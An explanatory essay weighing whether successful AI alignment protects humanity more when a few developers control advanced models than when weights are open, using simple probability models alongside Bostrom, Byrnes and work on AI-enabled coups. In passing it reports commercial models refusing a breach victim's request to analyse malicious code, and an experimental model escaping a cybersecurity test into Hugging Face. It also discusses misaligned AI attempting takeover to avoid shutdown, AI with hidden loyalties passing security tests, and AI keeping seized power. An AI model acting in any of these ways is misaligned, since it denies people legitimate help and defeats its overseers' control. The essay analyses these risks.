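# Does successful alignment protect humanity more when a few actors control advanced AI than when model weights are open?

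## What is being compared

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developer intends. Many people who worry about advanced AI hope alignment will remove most of the danger. How much it removes may depend on who else has advanced AI.

Suppose researchers find an alignment method that works, and the five companies with the most capable systems adopt it and keep it in place. A sixth developer has published a model of comparable ability, which anyone with the hardware can download, change and run without telling anybody. If the five companies held the only such systems, their success would provide nearly all the protection that alignment can offer. With the sixth model in circulation, safety also depends on what thousands of strangers do with their copies, and some of them will remove the alignment or never add it. This is the argument that successful alignment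 protects humanity a good deal when a few actors control advanced AI, and much less when anyone can download it.

The case considered here, in which closed systems turn out aligned and open ones dangerous, is hypothetical. Scott Alexander considered this possibility in his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, but also wrote that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

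### Alignment to whom

A system is aligned, in the sense used here, if it does what its maker intends, even if the maker's aims are bad. If a government trains a system to find dissidents, and it finds them without doing anything its makers did not want, it is aligned. So is a system that a company builds to corner a market, if it does so in the way the company intended. Some writers use "alignment" more ambitiously, to mean agreement between the system and human values at large. That usage merges the technical question of whether a system does what its maker wants with the moral and political question of whether its maker wants anything good. The two questions need separate answers, because someone can accept that alignment works perfectly and still fear the people giving the orders.

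A model that follows its developers' good intentions can still fail a user with good aims. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, the platform where developers publish most open models. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions led them to refuse to analyse some of the malicious code. Hugging Face then turned to a Chinese open model. The refusals seem consistent with successful alignment, since the developers wanted their models to be wary of malicious code, but the victim of the attack needed that code analysed.

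Successful alignment here means that the leading developers have a method that works and apply it to their own systems. Other systems may or may not be aligned. An unaligned system is a capable system that nobody ever aligned, or whose alignment somebody removed. It counts as unaligned even if it obeys its new owner perfectly. For example, a model that a criminal downloads and retrains to hack for him may serve him well, but it no longer has the aims its developer gave it.

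### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

A modern AI model consists largely of its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. The developer of a closed model keeps these numbers on servers it controls or trusts, and outsiders can only send requests and receive answers. The developer can therefore watch for abuse, tighten safeguards and cut people off. It can also apply different safeguards for different users. For example, TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as its Claude Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, and that Anthropic offers Mythos only to organisations it has vetted.

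Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them and modify them. Licences often set conditions, but these are hard to enforce against someone who already has the file. Meta's licence forbade military use, for example, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025, *Beyond the Binary*). Developers also cannot recall a model after release, so they cannot undo a mistake about what was safe to publish.

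People often call such models "open source", which overstates what they offer. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) defines an open-source model as one that also comes with its training code and either the training data or a detailed account of how its makers assembled it. Olmo, from the research institute Ai2, meets that standard, which let researchers insert new information into its training data and watch the model memorise or forget it. They could not have done this with the weights alone. Few leading models meet the standard. Analysts for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the data recipe the definition requires. Who can remove a model's alignment depends on who has its weights, while training data and code matter more for finding out what is wrong with it.

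### Open is not the same as many

Whether a model is open or closed depends on what its developer does with the weights after training. Discussions of this subject tend to conflate this with whether many developers or only a few can carry out the training, but all four combinations are possible.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the few developers at the top of the American industry, each keep the weights of their flagship models private. Many more developers release less capable models with open weights. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a curated index of open-weight models, listed 817 models from 270 organisations in September 2026.

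The two mixed combinations are easier to overlook. One is open weights from a single developer, as with Alibaba's Qwen family. Alibaba trains the base models, and others have built more than 170,000 models on top of them, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn survey. The other is closed weights with many developers, which would mean, for example, thirty companies and governments each training a powerful model and keeping its weights private. This combination has no clean example at the frontier because training there costs too much.

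Safety depends on the number of capable actors, *n*, meaning everyone able to train, modify or run a system that could cause a catastrophe. (A catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or a seizure of power by whoever controls it.) In the world of thirty locked-up models, *n* is about thirty. In a world where one company trains the only dangerous model and publishes it, *n* could be many thousands. Closing the weights also achieves little if everybody can train an equivalent model. A concentrated landscape, in which few actors control the most capable systems, therefore requires both that few can train such systems and that those few do not release them.

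### Training a model and modifying one

How large *n* becomes after a release depends on what people can do with the downloaded weights. Most cannot repeat the developer's training. Özcan and her co-authors describe that training as very resource-intensive, while changing a finished model's behaviour takes minimal cost and effort. The usual technique is fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing the training on a small set of new examples. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that adapting a model needs little data and computing power compared with training it, and that methods which adjust only a small part of the model lower the cost further.

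Running a large model is a separate hurdle. For Llama 3.1 405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of early 2025, Solaiman and colleagues estimated that a user needed at least eight specialised processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Moonshot AI's more recent Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a report on its release by the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression. Even the compressed version would fill eighteen of the 80-gigabyte processors that Solaiman and colleagues priced at roughly $25,000 each, for a total of $450,000, excluding servers. Renting is much cheaper for short jobs. Any firm, government or reasonably well-funded criminal group can therefore run the largest open-weight models, as can any individual willing to rent processors,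 but a laptop is not enough.

Alexander finds the difference between using a model and training one reassuring. When OpenAI planned in 2016 to publish its work, he and others objected because they expected that AI would take the form of algorithms that could leak, and that anyone with a model could then act as a frontier laboratory. Today, he writes, people who have a model can use it "but not improve upon it".

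That is probably right about hobbyists but too strong as a general rule. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from Kimi K3, whose weights were already public, by putting it through a large further round of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on coding, financial research and long-running tasks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The new model scored substantially higher on Agent Arena, a leaderboard that uses real working sessions to estimate how much better a model does than the average one. K3 scored 0.9% and K3.1 Pro scored 5.1%. Moonshot had its own staff, data and chips for this, and no hobbyist could have done the same. A rival company or a state perhaps could have, starting from the same download. What people can do with released weights therefore depends on their resources, and ranges from removing safeguards, which takes few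 resources, to something close to frontier development.

The number of actors who could cause a catastrophe, *n*, depends heavily on how capable a system they would need. If they would need a system better than any yet published, only the few actors who can train one could do it. If a published model with its safeguards removed is enough, so could anyone who can pay for a few weeks of rented processors.

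### The protective value of alignment

"Does alignment protect humanity more in one world than in another?" sounds like a question about which world is safer, and it isn't. The protective value of alignment is a difference between two probabilities:

V = P(no catastrophe, if alignment succeeds) − P(no catastrophe, if alignment fails)

The overall level of safety is the total probability of avoiding catastrophe. A world can score high on this measure and low on how much protection successful alignment adds, or the reverse. The figures below are invented to illustrate how the two can differ.

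| World | Chance of avoiding catastrophe if alignment succeeds | The same if alignment fails | Protective value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a few companies control dangerous systems | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| B: many people hold such systems, and defences are strong | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| C: many people hold such systems, and defences are weak | 45% | 40% | 5 points |

In world A, nearly everything depends on whether the companies' alignment method works. In world B, this hardly matters, because society can absorb what an unaligned system does. In world C, it also hardly matters, because the leading developers align their own systems but others do not, and the unaligned systems do the damage. Alignment has the same protective value in B and C, even though B is a much better world to live in.

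The argument from the opening case is, in effect, that releasing the weights of capable models turns A into C. A defender of open weights can answer that it turns A into something like B, since people who hold capable models can use them to defend themselves. Both sides would agree that protective value falls, but they disagree about the level of safety, and evidence that alignment matters less in an open world won't settle that disagreement. For the same reason, "yes" would be an incomplete answer to the question of whether alignment protects more under concentration, because openness could still be either the safer or the more dangerous choice.

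The definition also allows V to be negative. If successful alignment gives a would-be dictator a system that obeys him, and failure would have left him with one he could not rely on, then success has made a catastrophe more likely.

### Who has what in late 2026

At the start of December 2026 the strongest models are closed. In November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released three Gemini 4 models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, all without their weights. On Arena, where people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them, models from Google, Meta and Anthropic took the top ten places in the week to 22 November, and the highest-placed Chinese model, Kimi K3, came 22nd, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). These votes measure taste as much as ability, and Kimi K3 ranks a few places above its own improved successor. A comparison of eight open-weight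 and five closed models that Amazon (2026) published on 1 December is better evidence of where the lead lies. A closed model came first on eleven of the twelve benchmarks, but the margins varied widely. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at the command line, the best closed models scored 65.2 and the best open one 63.3. On Amazon's internal set of very long tasks, the scores were 72.6 and 20.5. Most of these numbers come from Amazon's own runs, and Amazon had its own model to promote.

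Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3 from Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Kimi K3.1 Pro joined them on 5 November and immediately ranked first among open-weight models on Agent Arena, and thirteenth among all models. Hall cites a Mozilla count in which seven of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many models, were Chinese and open-weight.

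The national pattern has exceptions on both sides. Amazon, one of the companies behind a July open letter in favour of open weights, released an open-weight model called Ergo, with 1.1 trillion parameters, on 1 December. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that the licence lets people modify and redistribute the model subject to an acceptable-use policy. Ergo beat every other open-weight model on Amazon's internal tests, though Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored it on eight of the nine public benchmarks in the same table. Alibaba kept its newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed when it launched the model in November. The "comparable" downloadable model of the opening case is therefore close to reality for some kinds of work and far from it for others. On most published estimates, the best open-weight models trail the closed ones by months.

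## The case that alignment protects more when few actors control AI

Written out as premises, the argument for concentration goes like this:

1. Aligning a system costs its developer something.
2. Actors differ in how careful they are, and some will not pay that cost.
3. Nobody can recall a model's weights after release, so careless and malicious people who have them keep them.
4. One unaligned system may be enough to cause a catastrophe.
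5. So the more capable actors there are, the less humanity gains when the leading developers align their own systems.

Someone can accept that alignment protects more when few actors control AI and still distrust those actors. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, for example, argues that built-in safeguards are woefully inadequate for very powerful systems and that releasing such systems openly is even worse.

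### Why some actors would skip alignment

Nobody has a working alignment method yet, so nobody knows how much using one would set a developer back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) describes two ways it could. If the controls take six months to design and test after the rest of the system works, a team that does this may lose its lead to a team that doesn't. A safe system might also run slower than an unsafe one, say by a factor of a hundred. A developer far ahead of its rivals could accept either disadvantage for a while, but a developer in a close race could not. Bostrom expected openness to make the race closer, because developers who share their algorithms differ mainly in data and computing power.

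He mostly used "openness" to mean publishing source code and research. Releasing weights makes misuse easier, but it does less than publishing code and research to narrow the gap between competing developers, since most recipients cannot build a better system from the weights.

Companies have only a weak incentive to align AI, even without a race. Safety is partly a public good, meaning everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid for it. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that a company bears the costs of its safety measures but cannot capture all the benefits. Each company therefore has a reason to spend too little and rely on the others. Users can also have innocent reasons to want fewer safeguards, as Hugging Face did after the attack on it.

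The argument needs only one team to give in to these pressures, and Bostrom claims that a large enough pool of competitors will probably contain at least one willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, gives several reasons to expect such a team. Profit can conflict with safety. The risks are so uncertain that developers can easily convince themselves they will find a solution in time. And a small minority might deliberately give an AI a drive to preserve itself, because they would welcome being ruled by one.

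Bengio also separates the problem of controlling AI from the problem of coordinating the people who build it. With perfect coordination, he writes, alignment would not be strictly necessary, because everyone could agree to avoid experiments that might produce an uncontrollable system. This helps explain the appeal of having few actors control AI. Far fewer people would need to coordinate, although they might still fail to do so.

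Even if every actor were careful and well-meaning, having more of them would raise the risk that one releases a dangerous model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of altruists who can each take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgment of whether the step is good, the group will take it more often than it should, because it only takes one person who overrates it. If each developer independently has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that a dangerous model is safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is 23% with five developers and 99% with a hundred. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

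Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity" that would discourage people from acting alone in such cases. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that they concede the historical record does not support the principle. That is a reasonable objection to a general rule against acting alone, since many unilateral acts have turned out well. But the arithmetic still holds when the step really is harmful and the judgments are independent. It also applies to decisions to release model weights. If one of five developers misjudges one release, the number of capable actors can go from five to thousands.

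### Why one unaligned system may be enough

Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essay notes that no creator can permanently align a downloadable model, because anyone can retrain it. The number of people able to run a given model also tends to grow, because processors get cheaper and the file stays available. But defences can improve too, so a published model may become less dangerous as it ages.

Bostrom later described the general form of this worry, with AI as at most one instance, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and it could not be put back: "We can invent but we cannot un-invent." The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the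 devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everybody abhors, no mechanism reliably solves global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false.

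Bostrom's main illustration is a world of "easy nukes", where anybody could set off an atomic bomb with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Real atomic bombs require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Nearly everyone in the imagined world would still refuse to use such a bomb, but Bostrom thinks a small fraction of people, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy cities even at great cost to themselves. If one in a million of those who hold a weapon would use it without provocation, a handful of holders is not very alarming, but among a hundred million holders about a hundred will use it.

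In the argument for concentration, a sufficiently capable open-weight model is something like the nuclear weapon in Bostrom's thought experiment, which anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom does not make this claim about any actual model, but he says that greater caution by one actor would do "basically nothing" against this kind of vulnerability. Alignment work by the leading developers is caution of that sort, because it covers only their own systems.

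The same paper also describes a scenario in which concentration offers little protection. In this scenario, which Bostrom calls "safe first strike", only a few powerful actors can cause the disaster, but all of them have strong incentives to do so. Similarly, if military or commercial pressure led all five leading developers to skip alignment, concentrating AI among them would not protect humanity.

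Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, argues that in many scenarios aligned systems would fail to stop an unaligned one. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task.) Attack may be easier than defence, the defenders may lack resources, and people may not trust even a well-behaved AGI enough to let it do what defence requires. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, social resilience or global coordination would overcome these problems. The remaining options are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or building a friendly AGI that defends people and that they cannot correct or switch off. He thinks it unlikely that anybody would carry these out well.

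If Byrnes is right, the breakthrough chance, *h*, is high. He argues from scenarios rather than measurements, and much of what follows depends on his argument.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists call safety a "weakest-link" public good when the least careful participant determines how safe everyone is. They had usually assumed that the total amount of a public good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. Under the weakest-link rule, everybody gets the smallest amount that anyone contributes, which Hirshleifer (1985), a correction to the article, writes as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is the contribution of person *i*. The standard example is a circular island on which each resident builds a stretch of the dike. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, however high the others are. Under the best-shot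 rule, everybody gets the largest contribution, or X = max xᵢ. If many laboratories look for a vaccine, for example, only one has to find it.

Discovering an alignment method is close to a best-shot problem, because one laboratory can find it and publish it for everyone else. Adoption is closer to a weakest-link problem, because every capable actor has to apply the method. If the leading developers succeed, they therefore solve the discovery problem but only part of the adoption problem.

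Kovenock and Roberson, who study conflict, apply the weakest-link idea to terrorism. After the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, it told her that she would have to be lucky every time, but "we only have to be lucky once". A government that wants to prevent every attack is in the same position as the islanders, because one successful attack anywhere means it has failed.

Hirshleifer's main result, however, was that people under-provide a public good less severely under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and more severely under the best-shot rule. An islander who builds a low dike cannot rely on his neighbours' high ones, because water will come in over his own stretch and flood him too. Experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed the theory. A developer that understood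 its own unaligned system could kill its staff along with everybody else would have a similar reason to be careful.

That reasoning works for people who want to prevent a catastrophe and know how much protection that requires. It does not work for the "apocalyptic residual", who want a catastrophe, or for a developer who sincerely but mistakenly believes that its safeguards are sufficient. The argument for concentration relies on such people existing, and the chance that at least one capable actor is among them rises with the number of capable actors, *n*.

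### The arithmetic

An unaligned system would not necessarily cause a catastrophe, so the pure weakest-link rule is too strict. A simple model can allow for this. Each capable actor skips or removes alignment with probability 1 − *a*, where *a* is the adoption rate. An unaligned system then causes a catastrophe with probability *h*. The chance that a given actor causes one is therefore (1 − *a*)*h*, and the chance that the actor does not is 1 − (1 − *a*)*h*. If the actors are independent of one another, the chance that none of the *n* actors causes a catastrophe is the product of these terms:

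P(no catastrophe) = (1 − (1 − a)h)^n

This assumes that aligned systems never cause a catastrophe, so it leaves out misuse by the people who control them. It also assumes the same adoption rate whether few or many actors control AI. That probably favors the open-weights case, because five large companies are easier to inspect and punish than a thousand unknown actors. All inputs below are illustrative. Successful alignment means that 99% of actors adopt it, and failed alignment means that no one has an alignment method to adopt.

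| Breakthrough chance (h) | Capable actors (n) | No catastrophe if alignment succeeds (a = 0.99) | No catastrophe if alignment fails (a = 0) | Protective value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.975 | 0.031 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.007 | about 0 | 0.007 |
| 0.001 | 5 | 0.99995 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.368 | 0.62 |

With *h* at 0.5, the model supports the argument for concentration. There is a 95% chance that all five companies in the closed world adopt alignment, in which case there is no catastrophe. In the open world, about ten of the thousand actors skip it, and avoiding catastrophe is like winning about ten coin tosses in a row. Alignment raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by 94 percentage points in the closed world and by less than one in the open world.

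When *h* is 0.001, the ranking reverses. Alignment adds half a percentage point of safety in the closed world and 62 points in the open one.

This follows from the expected number of catastrophic breakthroughs, which is *nh* if nobody aligns anything. An adoption rate of 99% divides this number by a hundred. For the four rows of the table, it falls from 2.5 to 0.025, from 500 to 5, from 0.005 to 0.00005, and from 1 to 0.01. Alignment helps a lot when it reduces the expected number from around one or more to well below one. It helps little if the number is still far above one afterwards, as it is when a thousand actors each have an even chance of breaking through. It also helps little if the number was already close to zero, as it is when five actors each pose a risk of one in a thousand, because a catastrophe was unlikely anyway.

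For small values of *h*, the protective value is approximately

V ≈ e^(−(1 − a)nh) − e^(−nh)

As the number of actors grows, the protection from alignment rises from zero to a peak and then falls back towards zero. With *a* at 0.99, the peak under the exact formula is at seven actors if *h* is 0.5, and at about 4,650 if *h* is 0.001. So alignment doesn't always protect more when fewer actors control AI. With five actors in the concentrated world and a thousand in the open one, it protects more in the concentrated world only if *h* is above roughly 0.095. That threshold is about 0.26 if the open world has a hundred actors, and about 0.02 if it has ten thousand.

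The closed world is still safer in every comparison in the table, including the one in which alignment adds almost nothing to its safety. The model all but guarantees this result because, as long as *a* and *h* stay fixed, each additional actor adds risk without adding protection. Someone who believes the open world is safer has to argue that openness lowers *h*, perhaps by giving defenders better tools, or that controller misuse adds a large risk to the closed world.

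### How many actors could skip alignment

Very high adoption of alignment could in principle make the open world safe. With a thousand actors and *h* at 0.5, a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe requires that only about one actor in 10,000 skip alignment. With five actors, as many as one in fifty could skip it for the same level of safety. With ten thousand actors, only about one in 100,000 could.

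There is some reason to hope for such rates. Customers have little use for an assistant that pursues aims of its own, so companies would pay for at least part of alignment without being asked to. Blomquist and her co-authors also note that some safety work makes a system more capable, so a developer who skipped it would end up with a worse product. Most people who download an aligned model would have no reason to change its aims, so they would adopt alignment without extra effort or expense.

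Alignment is commercially valuable, though, mostly because it makes a system reliably do what its user asks. It protects strangers by making the system refuse some requests, or keep to its developer's limits when its user wants it to go further. A fraudster wants the reliability as much as any company does, but doesn't want the refusals. Making alignment cheaper persuades people who would have skipped it to save money, but not people whose plans it obstructs.

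The number of such people depends on what counts as getting in the way. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the people who want mass destruction. If the true figure were one in a million, capable actors resembled the general population, and nobody else skipped alignment, the thousand-actor world would have a 99.95% chance of avoiding catastrophe even with *h* at 0.5. With a million capable actors, the chance would be 61%. So in a world of thousands of actors, the apocalyptic residual would probably not push the rate above one in 10,000, but people with more ordinary motives, such as crime, curiosity, haste or a dislike of restrictions, easily could.

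Most of those people do not want a catastrophe, however, and their systems may be much less likely to cause one. Suppose that ten in a thousand actors skip alignment as before, but that nine of the ten run systems with a breakthrough chance of 0.001 and only the tenth runs one with a chance of 0.5. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 60%, compared with 0.7% if all ten are equally dangerous. The remaining 40% chance of catastrophe is still alarming. How far the better figure applies depends on the kind of danger. A thief who retrains a model to steal does not want to cause mass death, but his intentions may not matter much if the retraining leaves him with a system he cannot control.

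Modest improvements in adoption do little when there are many actors. If the share of actors who skip alignment falls from 1% to 0.5%, with *h* at 0.5, the risk of catastrophe among five actors falls by half, from about 2.5% to 1.2%. Among a thousand actors, it falls by only about 8%, from 99.3% to 91.8%. Bostrom gives a similar figure for a different reason. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from technologies like easy nukes by perhaps 5% or 10%, because nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how few people it would take to devastate civilisation, and halving the residual only helps in a narrow range of cases.

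### When actors are not independent

The formula multiplies probabilities, which assumes that actors decide independently and that society's chance of withstanding one unaligned system doesn't depend on whether it withstood the others. Both assumptions are unrealistic, and relaxing them changes the results considerably.

In the extreme case, all the actors make the same decision, with a 99% chance that everybody adopts alignment and a 1% chance that nobody does. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 99% with either five actors or a thousand, even with *h* at 0.5. Alignment's protective value is 0.96 in the closed world and 0.99 in the open one, so the argument for concentration disappears.

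In practice, open-model users' choices are correlated to some extent. Thousands of open models descend from a few base models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, and if the developer aligned the base model well, everyone who left its aims unchanged would inherit that alignment. A law or a widely used training tool could have a similar effect. But this correlation only covers people who keep the default. Someone who deliberately removes a model's alignment can also publish the altered version for others to use.

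Bostrom warns that openness could also spread mistakes. It could encourage laboratories to use the same code, and AIs built from the same template might all contain the same flaw in their controls. If an alignment method is defective, actors who adopt it faithfully are no safer than those who adopt none.

Breakthroughs are probably correlated as well. If hospitals and power grids can withstand one unaligned system, they can probably withstand another of similar ability. Suppose that *h* is 0.5 only because nobody knows whether the defences work, and that they are equally likely to stop every unaligned system or none. A thousand actors at 99% adoption then have a 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe, up from 0.7%. But they would have the same chance if alignment failed, so alignment still adds almost nothing. With five actors, it raises the chance from 50% to about 98%. Under this assumption,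 alignment still protects more when few actors control AI, but the open world is much safer than the independent model suggested.

Attempts may also come one after another, with time to learn between them. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* suggests that a misaligned system that expects its developers to shut it down or replace it might attempt a takeover even with little chance of success. Early attempts by systems no stronger than their human opponents therefore seem plausible. A failed attempt would be a warning, and if people acted on it, *h* would be lower for the next one. If a few actors controlled AI, they could also switch off the systems involved and hold back the next model until they understood what had gone wrong. If the weights were published, people could improve their defences and stop further releases, but existing copies would remain in circulation.

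## The case that concentration moves the danger to whoever controls aligned AI

An aligned system does what its controllers want, and one of them may want to rule the country. The formula so far omits this danger because it counts every aligned system as harmless. This objection is compatible with everything above about reckless strangers with downloaded models. The worry is that when a few actors control AI, everyone else depends on them, and better alignment lets those few do more with it.

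### A coup without accomplices

Seizing a country has always taken many people. Soldiers have to follow the plotters' orders, officials have to process the paperwork, and engineers have to keep the power and broadcasts running. Any of them can refuse. The men who tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 included the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB, but the elite unit they needed refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

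AI that could do these people's jobs would make their consent unnecessary. The AI would have to be aligned, at least with the plotter, since nobody can rely on soldiers in a coup if they may pursue their own aims. Progress on alignment therefore makes this danger worse.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to take over an established democracy. In the most overt route, a head of state or a general replaces human staff with AI systems that obey only him. This might look like ordinary modernisation. An army that buys autonomous weapons has to decide whose orders they follow. If they follow every order from the commander-in-chief, nobody in the chain of command is left to object to an illegal one.

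Hidden loyalties would give a similar power to people with no formal authority over soldiers. The heads of an AI company could train a system that passes every security test but secretly serves them, and an army might then install it in its robots. The plotters would not need the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out. AI systems that help train their successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

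A third route, exclusive access to capabilities, is slower and doesn't require secretly loyal AI. A few insiders at a company or in a government would have AI that surpasses people at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading and hacking, while everyone else had much weaker AI. The insiders could use this advantage to gain influence until a coup became feasible.

Having few developers makes it easier to conceal an AI system's loyalties and to keep access exclusive. The number of developers matters less to a leader whose AI workforce is openly loyal to him, since he needs only one willing supplier and a government that lets him go ahead.

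A coup attempt might also end with no human in charge. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *AI-Enabled Coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them, and could not easily have people control it while it did so. If the AI were less aligned than they believed, it could keep that power for itself.

### Does better alignment mean more misuse?

The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine whether alignment and misuse really trade off. Their starting point is a dilemma:

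1. An AGI that far surpasses people at intellectual work could probably dominate humanity.
2. If it is misaligned, it will probably try, because power helps with almost any goal.
3. If it is aligned, the people it obeys can use it to dominate everyone else.
4. So both failure and success at alignment threaten catastrophe.

They think the third step does not follow from the definition of alignment alone. If an AGI served the interests of every being that matters morally, nobody would be left out for it to harm. Alignment also comes in degrees, so a system might be aligned enough not to seize power for itself, but not enough to carry out a tyrant's long and complicated plan. Whether there is a tradeoff thus depends on the methods developers use.

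Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look at two families of methods. Representation engineering changes a model's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal activity, for example to make it more honest. Learning from feedback trains a model to give answers that evaluators prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its scores guide the original model's training. Direct preference optimisation skips the second model, and constitutional AI replaces the human evaluators with an AI.

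All of these methods give fine control over what a model does, for bad aims as well as good ones. Inserting the opposite pattern makes a model more dishonest. Constitutional AI's developers acknowledged that their method could make harmful systems easier to train. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse would be extremely hard without any such method, because an unaligned AI would be too unpredictable to use.

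How someone can misuse a model depends on their access to it. Anyone who can send it requests can try to trick it into ignoring its safeguards. Retraining it with human feedback requires at least a fine-tuning service, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity, which only the developer has if the model is closed. Publishing the weights gives everyone all of these options, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call it the form of deployment most vulnerable to catastrophic misuse. But they also count concentrated power as a crucial factor in misuse, and leave open which effect is larger.

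Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument is most convincing about developers, who can retrain a system whenever they like. It is less convincing about ordinary users, because the same training that makes a model useful to them also teaches it to refuse dangerous requests, and the balance between usefulness and refusal could improve. They themselves call their conclusion speculative and do not recommend giving up on alignment. Even if alignment always increased the risk of misuse, it could still be worth having if it reduced the risk of an AI takeover by more.

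### One project or several

If a few controllers are dangerous, a single one may be worse. Hadshar and Davidson, who also worked on the study of coups, discuss merging all Western AGI development into one project in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organisation Forethought.

The main attraction of a single project is that it would have no Western competitor to race, so it could spend more time on safety. Pooling the West's processors might also lengthen its lead over China, leaving it more room to slow down when the systems became dangerous. A single project would probably also be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer systems to secure and the American government's help in securing them.

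Each of these benefits could be small. Companies also compete to look responsible, and regulation could restrain the worst of the racing without a merger. China might respond to a merger by combining its own projects and trying harder to steal the model. A large enough project would have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones.

Forethought is more confident that merging would concentrate power. Rival developers have the expertise to notice misconduct and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell their best systems to keep up with one another, while a monopolist could keep its best system to itself. A single project would probably work more closely with the government, because one president can pay close attention to one project but not to ten. Merging would therefore make a coup easier, including one that relied on hidden loyalties.

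Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that merging would be bad on balance, though they are very unsure. That guess depends partly on how likely they think a misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe. They put the chance below 10% and say many others put it higher. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept all their points about power and still want a single project. They also think how well a project is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several.

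The argument against having one developer does not support having thousands of capable actors. Forethought counts a lower risk of theft and proliferation among the advantages of merging, which would make little sense if wider access were always safer.

### Adding misuse to the formula

Controller misuse, *m*, is the chance that the people who control aligned systems use them to seize power or do comparable harm. The closed world's chance of avoiding catastrophe, if alignment succeeds, becomes

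P(no catastrophe) = (1 − m) × (1 − (1 − a)h)^n

The open world keeps the old formula, which in effect sets controller misuse there to zero. This simplification favours open weights, because the leading developers would still exist in an open world and still own most of the computing power. As before, the closed world has five capable actors, the open world has a thousand, and 99% of them adopt alignment.

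| Assumption about unaligned systems | Closed world, m = 0 | Closed world, m = 10% | Open world | Break-even m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 0.5 | 97.5% | 87.8% | 0.7% | about 99% |
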